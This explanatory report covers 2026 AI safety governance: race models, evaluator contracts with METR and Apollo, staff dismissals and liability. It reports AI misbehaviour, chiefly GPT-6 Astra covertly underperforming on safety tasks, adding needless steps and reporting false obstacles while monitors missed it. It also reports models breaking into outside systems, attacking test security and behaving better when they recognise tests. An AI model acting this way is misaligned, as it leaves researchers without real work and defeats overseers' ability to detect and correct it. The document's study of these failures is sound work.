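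The AI agent that did the searching missed a set of transcripts, which employees discovered in August while collecting files for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic later explained that the set contained a fourth break-in, from January. It happened because staff had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a far larger figure for the search as a whole.

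Company leaders can easily ask their staff about problems, but this kind of monitoring fails when the staff don't know about them either, as happened at Anthropic. Staff there went looking because a rival had disclosed a similar problem, and they found the last case because an outsider was going to read the files.

In August, OpenAI's researchers found a subtler problem with GPT-6 Astra. When they used it for safety research, it added needless steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher spent days using it to study sabotage by AI models and made no progress, then progressed quickly with a different model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

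To check this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The tasks in each pair differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it didn't. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

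OpenAI's monitors hadn't flagged the sessions that first worried the researchers. According to passages of OpenAI's report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's written reasoning in most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to do less. Software that reads a model's reasoning will have trouble catching underperformance when the reasoning shows no decision to underperform.

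The most likely explanation is excessive caution. The six-percentage-point gap fell only to five points when OpenAI excluded open refusals, but to less than one point when it excluded every case in which Astra's reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful increased the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's written reasoning.

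Whatever the cause, this is a serious problem for a safety team that uses AI in its own research. A researcher may conclude that a safeguard can't be built when the model has quietly done only part of the work. The people who caught the problem knew from experience how fast such work should go, and this kind of unwritten knowledge makes insiders valuable.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two weeks after researchers first reported the problem, and published its findings on 4 November. Around the time of the release, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was very worried about it (Transformer). OpenAI acknowledged in its release documents that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The early reports were anecdotes, and OpenAI may have needed two months to test them properly. In the meantime, outsiders who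 used Astra for safety research had only a general warning.

Good results from internal tests need the same caution. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but Mowshowitz describes it as highly aware of when people are testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere.

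### Why a company that knows the danger may still race

A safety team could overcome all these problems and still lose the argument about whether to go ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why, using a mathematical model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.

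In the economists' model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety spending lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every company, whichever one causes it.

When more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them. They still race because, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

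An invented example, much simpler than the economists' model, shows how this can happen. The winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs each company $50 billion. Each company is equally likely to win. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Companies in the race | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected gain for each | Expected loss for each | Net result for each | Result for one that drops out |
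|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 45 | 5 | +40 | −4 |
| 5 | 20% | 16 | 10 | +6 | −9 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 15 | −8 | −14.5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the chance of a catastrophe falls to 8%, 18% or 29% when one company drops out. With ten companies, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out expects to lose $14.5 billion instead of $8 billion, because the other nine keep trying to build AGI and it can no longer win the prize.

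In this example, a safety team that reported a 30% risk would be right, and the company's leaders could believe the report and still race. They might also ask for regulation, because a rule that slowed every company would spare them a race none of them wants. The model helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in going faster.

In the model, reducing the number of companies lowers the danger, though Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits customers. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also leaves more room for safety work when there are few companies, but raises the risk when the market is above the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few companies, and frontier AI may be such an industry.

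A company can also help by convincingly promising to move more slowly, since its rivals then have less reason to hurry and should slow down as well. A public AI project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private companies. Both commitments have to be believable, and rivals can't rely much on a pause in training that could end next week.

The companies in this model choose their speed once, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the further the leading company gets ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, companies that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as the research does. If one company is ahead,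 the other races to catch up, while the leader advances to a point it chooses and waits.

When the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, they may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer in their interest, even without a government to restrain them. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that hides its progress can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Rivals can't see systems like the experimental model behind the Hugging Face incident.

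*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that companies will race even when the shared catastrophe could be existential. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about what companies stand to gain. In that paper, as in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the first company to reach AGI wins a lasting advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such endpoint. A company's profits grow with its abilities, and it wants to keep earning them. Restraint without outside help is much more plausible if AI is a long-running business than if it is a single race with one winner.

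### Can a company slow down alone?

Leaders of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that AI development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, arguing that a company that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work without making the world safer.

OpenAI slowed down alone when it announced a two-week pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). PYMNTS contrasted the pause with Meta's approach in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A company can evidently stop for some weeks, or give up a model, without waiting for its rivals.

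The claim is more convincing for a slowdown of a year. OpenAI says even its short pauses hurt its competitive position and argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Such statements also benefit the companies by making the pace of development look like someone else's responsibility.

Some companies' safety rules take their rivals' behavior into account. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. With rules like these, the least careful company can influence what the others count as safe enough.

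The commercial pressure on OpenAI after the break-in doesn't clearly show that customers and investors reward safety, or that the more careful company will win in the end. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) described OpenAI as scrambling to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, and its customers may have preferred its products for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI hoped to attract businesses with Astra's speed and versatility, while warning that extra security checks could interrupt legitimate work.

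Customers are most likely to reward safety they can notice. A business will complain if an assistant deletes its files or lies about what it has done, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were similar. But hardly any customer could have noticed that OpenAI had failed to monitor a test of an experimental model. OpenAI reported that the break-in didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Its reputation suffered only after people learned what had happened at Hugging Face.

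Reputation also affects companies more slowly than competition does. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in 2026. Investors might punish a company for a scandal, but they might also punish it for falling behind, and they can see a missed launch much more easily than a disaster that was avoided.

### Conditions for an internal team to work

Someone close to the work needs the authority to stop it. The staff on call on 27 June considered stopping the test and decided against it, so authority alone was not enough. OpenAI's newer rule is better because staff who are unsure about one of the most severe alerts must pause the work. They can continue only if they can show that nothing is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each company name the person who can stop a model and say publicly whether anyone has used or tested that power. They would give more weight to how many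 decisions changed after a challenge than to how often someone stopped the work.

People who object also need protection. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that decisions be challenged before they are made, by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the answer. Some employees of AI companies do speak openly. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress tests of alignment at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, and he kept his job. It is less clear how often such objections change anything. Williams was free to voice his worry about Astra, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

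A safety team's budget should not depend on the next launch. If staff and computing power arrive only when a product needs approval, experimental models and long-term research will get whatever is left. A fixed share would help if outsiders could check that the team received it. The Superalignment promise was weak because they couldn't. A company can also pause other work until safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did in August. This gives researchers whose projects are paused a good reason to help build the safeguards. But it works only while the company's leaders refuse to lower the requirements, and the pressure on them grows as the delay continues.

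Internal safety teams are best suited to dangers that would mostly harm the company itself, such as theft of its secrets or a product that customers can't trust. They are weakest where strangers would bear most of the loss, as they would if a model helped someone spread a deadly virus. A company can give its team authority, protection and a budget by changing its own rules, but it has much less control over who suffers the harm.

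## What do contracts with outside evaluators bring to light?

The public learned of OpenAI's seven weeks of warnings only after the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside evaluator working inside a company might see such evidence earlier. The evaluator can start as soon as the company agrees, without waiting for a new law, but how much it can learn and publish depends on the contract terms the company accepts.

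### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment of its models and practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted on its promise 33 days later. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they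 would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI signed its agreements a month after that and gave each of its four evaluators a separate question. Apollo will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that models don't do so even under demanding tests, that none has tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to company statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

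| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert subversion |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves which employees may talk |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
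| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than Apollo's contract with OpenAI, because METR's team can follow a problem into parts of the company that nobody listed in advance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between checking how a developer reached its conclusions and testing the model again with independent methods. Apollo's contract allows independent tests, but only of claims that OpenAI has agreed to submit.

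Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety rules. Failure to follow those rules was much of the problem in the Hugging Face incident, when staff misread an alert and nobody was monitoring the tests. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

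Transluce also has only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions. That work would be more valuable, but it is not yet certain.

### Talking to employees

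Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, but Apollo can freely interview only people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Someone reading those messages before the Hugging Face break-in might have connected what separate teams knew.

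Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumour and honest mistakes, but it gives OpenAI the most control when no document supports the employee's account, which is also when an interview adds the most information.

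OpenAI answered these criticisms by pointing out that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. It said that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

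The access is deeper than most evaluators had before, and a pilot is a sensible way to start. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the agreements and Altman's promise, since Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier.

Even Anthropic withholds information directly relevant to safety from METR: the architecture, or internal design, of its models. It considers the risk of a leak too high. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had warned that new architectures could make AI more capable but harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An evaluator who can't see a model's design has to infer such a change from the model's behaviour.

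### Who decides what the public reads

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI about its internal monitoring. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

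Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR responded by publicly proposing private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its new terms the next day, though someone familiar with the talks said the company had already become more flexible.

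Anthropic is now building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier has similar publication rights and gives evaluators almost as much access as an employee. METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A mistake in that chapter could lead to many deaths, yet SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. The need to keep weapons information secret explains some of this restriction, but it doesn't require giving Anthropic a veto over publishing SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic said it would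 consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

No contract can list every file an evaluator will need, so it is useful for the evaluator to have the right to publish that a company has refused a request. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reported refusal costs a company $10 million in lost trust. The company will allow a finding that would cost it $4 million and block one that would cost it $40 million. Readers who understand this will treat each refusal as a sign of a damaging finding, which makes refusing more expensive. But they can't always assume the worst, because some secrets deserve protection.

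### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

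Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR objected to the small number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

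Anthropic then prepared changes, which METR considered in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported. This finding was useful even though the conclusion was probably right, because a company that reasons badly about a weak model may reason the same way about a dangerous one.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under quite different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

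METR had extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR's May review of the February report had mainly criticised the quality of an argument. With better access, METR could also question whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's own threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

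Those findings came from an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and METR attributed most of it to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The investigation also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The acceleration is much harder to see without the scores of internal models, so outsiders could hardly have established it on their own.

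Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it deserves the same caution METR urged about the survey in Anthropic's February report.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted parts included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers can see that METR found no major bottleneck, but they can't check the analysis behind that finding.

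Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real safety reason, but Anthropic would want to keep the same facts from its competitors even if they posed no danger. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation on uncutnews.ch.

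### Other findings and what came of them

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

Evaluators can influence a company's tests before it publishes the results. In 2025, while OpenAI was studying whether someone could retrain gpt-oss, a model it planned to release for download, to do harm, METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR (2025) judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. For example, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated its models' performance and ran the models again. It also explained why it had rejected the other recommendations, which let METR assess its reasons.

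Finding that a model is not substantially riskier than others doesn't establish that any of them is safe. Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for signs that it might deceive people or sabotage their work. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports that it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. But when OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the chance to attack the security systems around a test, the model tried to do so in more than half of runs.

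METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face incident was published under limits similar to those on its report on Anthropic. OpenAI redacted parts of it, and METR (2026) acknowledged that it and OpenAI could not agree on some of the wording. OpenAI also wrote its own account, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Government testers face limits too. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

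### Money and other business

Anthropic writes that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture tests that principle because Accenture is a commercial consulting firm, unlike METR and SecureBio, which are nonprofits. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on plans to evaluate models, try to break their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended.

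A commercial evaluator can bring more staff and may be better at delivering work on time. But a consulting firm can earn far more from helping businesses adopt AI than from assessing it. If a harsh report put that income at risk, the firm would have a reason to soften the report, even if its fee for the assessment stayed the same.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI raises a related concern. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but evaluators who hope for such an offer have a reason to please the likely buyer. Mowshowitz thinks the agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the work is meant first for OpenAI's own researchers. Such an arrangement may be very useful, but it is closer to hiring a specialist than to commissioning an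 audit.

OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to fund evaluators or subsidise their computing, with no payment depending on the result, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. These terms protect a single assessment but do less to protect the next one, because the company can still choose a different evaluator. Nonprofits could also lose support from AI companies. METR says on its website that such companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. An experiment in India that changed who assigned and paid pollution auditors suggests that such arrangements affect what auditors report.

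### The company's hold over its evaluator

These agreements are incomplete contracts. While the two sides settle what the contract left open, the company owns the offices, computers and models that the evaluator needs. OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to a report on the Russian site The Geek. Each of these reasons is sometimes legitimate, but Apollo may be unable to tell whether a particular refusal is.

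Such bargaining had started before OpenAI signed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. After the signing, OpenAI and METR had agreed only in principle to a second assessment of the company's monitoring and still had to settle its scope. An evaluator in that position has to decide whether to insist on a better contract or accept what is offered and hope for more later.

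This is a hold-up problem, because at renewal the company can narrow the contract, choose a gentler evaluator or let the agreement lapse without announcing a reason. A company can also suspend the work, as Anthropic did with good cause. After Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and later resumed them with new requirements for the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

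The evaluator has some power of its own. Few organisations have METR's experience, and Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted it. If METR left one of them and explained why, the company would attract the sort of attention it had hoped the agreement would prevent. But METR would also lose access to the company's models, so it can't threaten to leave over every disputed file.

Giving evaluators the same kind of evidence at every company has a partial precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. If companies routinely gave this access, it would be easier to replace an evaluator, but also easier to dismiss one for bad reasons unless someone other than the company made the choice.

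Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. A legal duty such as Illinois's audit requirement would go further by requiring companies to have an auditor, while the White House accord lets companies choose their own.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

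Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the researcher to delete messages automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

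OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers had made public. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

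The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents think. Balesni denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

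Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and self-deleting messages could be a sign of concealment or an ordinary privacy setting. Either way, the dismissals can discourage other employees, who will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know what counted as a violation. The researchers said their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak freely, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reported.

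The list of approved interviewees gives the employees on it some assurance that talking to Apollo is part of their job, an assurance Korbak thought he already had. For everyone else, it makes a private conversation with an evaluator riskier. A written rule that no one may lose their job for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith would protect both groups better. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still dismiss someone for giving secrets to a competitor.

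### Levels of access and assurance

When a company says outsiders have evaluated its model, readers need to know what the outsiders saw. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common way to describe this. They distinguished access to the model, information about it and the time available, and combined access and information into three levels.

At the first level, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers but gets little other information. At the second, it can see some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about the model. At the third, it has full access to the internal workings and gets comprehensive information. Each step makes the evaluator less likely to overlook a dangerous ability but raises the cost of keeping the model secure. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires "appropriate" access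 without defining it, and the levels could help provide a definition.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing organisation called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels use more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells the auditor. The highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The framework also recommends auditing the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

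The two scales measure different things, so an evaluator could have full access to a model for a week and learn nothing about whether managers ignore warnings. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce seem closest to AVERI's lowest level, since they are short and cover selected subjects. METR's role at Anthropic probably ranks higher because METR can examine incidents and practices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has signed an agreement designed to withstand deliberate deception, and a company that hid a model from its evaluators might well go undetected.

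### What evaluation costs

METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. The money is for all its projects, including company assessments, incident investigations and research on AI abilities. It is a large sum for a nonprofit of this kind, but a shortage of staff may limit the work more than a shortage of money. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of rotating staff.

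Six people will miss a lot, but they can still accomplish a good deal if they choose what to examine, because the company won't know in advance which files they will read. Anthropic's staff, after all, found a fourth break-in while collecting files for METR.

Company staff also have to set up accounts, find records, answer questions and check draft reports for secrets. During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted its two visitors on site and made them use devices that never left the building. The pilot ran for three weeks from 21 July, when OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the break-in, so at least some of this work competed with urgent repairs for staff time.

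Evaluators must protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its own staff. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake. In 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside testing can also cause accidents. ITPro reported that mistakes in how one firm, Irregular, set up tests had led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

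### When an evaluation contract is worth its cost

An evaluator needs the right to publish a conclusion without the company's approval and the right to state what the company withheld. Anthropic's agreement with METR grants both, and Apollo's mostly does. If the evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and report whether it reached the same view. The public would then rely on two independent judgements, but a few more people would know the secret.

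The evaluator should also be able to change its plan when it finds something strange. The contract could reserve part of the evaluator's time, perhaps a quarter, for questions not listed at the start. It could also name someone outside the company's management to settle disputes over access within a few days. Without a quick decision, the company can win a dispute during a four-month contract by taking two months to answer.

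Renewal of an evaluator's contract should not depend on pleasing the company. A longer contract helps, as does a separate fund or a trust that chooses the evaluator. All of these require the company to give up some control, which it will be least willing to do when it has something to hide.

Finally, the results have to arrive while somebody can still use them. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later, when the company had already finished training at least two newer models. The review could improve Anthropic's next risk report, but it came too late to inform the decision to build the newer models. To influence such a decision, evaluators would have to give their findings to a board or public authority before the training run starts.

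## Can liability, insurance and customer contracts make companies take care?

A company can ignore an evaluator's warning, but it will find this harder if doing so could cost it a lot of money. Liability makes whoever causes a stranger's loss pay for it. In Coase's example, a rancher who had to pay for the crops his cattle trampled would lose money on his fourth and fifth steers, so he wouldn't keep them.

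Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law, which compensates people for wrongs outside a contract, suits AI better than a tax would. A government can tax carbon dioxide because a ton of it does about the same damage whoever emits it, but it would struggle to set the right tax on a single decision in an AI laboratory. Weil expects that victims can often trace harm to an AI system's developer after it has happened. Tracing is less likely to succeed if someone has secretly used a model to plan an attack.

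California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is an early test. International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court may count differently, and an order to change its testing or give up profits could cost the company far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

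Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power to help others defend themselves. OpenAI had not agreed by early August, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### A company can lose only what it has

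Suppose a hypothetical AI model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected cost to society of $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $300 million a year would remove the risk and leave society $700 million a year better off. But a company with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it rejects the precaution.

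Better courts wouldn't change the company's decision, because they can't collect money it doesn't have. Being unable to pay, or "judgment-proof", is one of the conditions under which Shavell preferred regulation. It is conceivable that AI could cause more harm than a company could pay for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

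Liability works much better for accidents a company could pay for. If a model had a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the company would expect to lose $500 million a year and would be willing to spend $300 million to prevent that harm.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

An insurer takes on a company's possible loss in return for a premium, so the company starts paying for the risk before any disaster happens. The insurer can also charge careful companies less, leave a company to pay the first part of any loss, inspect its work, or refuse to cover it.

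Insurance can also make companies careless, which economists call moral hazard. If an insurer covered the full cost of the $50 billion accident for a fixed premium, the $300 million precaution would no longer save the company any money. The insurer has to supervise the company well enough to offset this carelessness.

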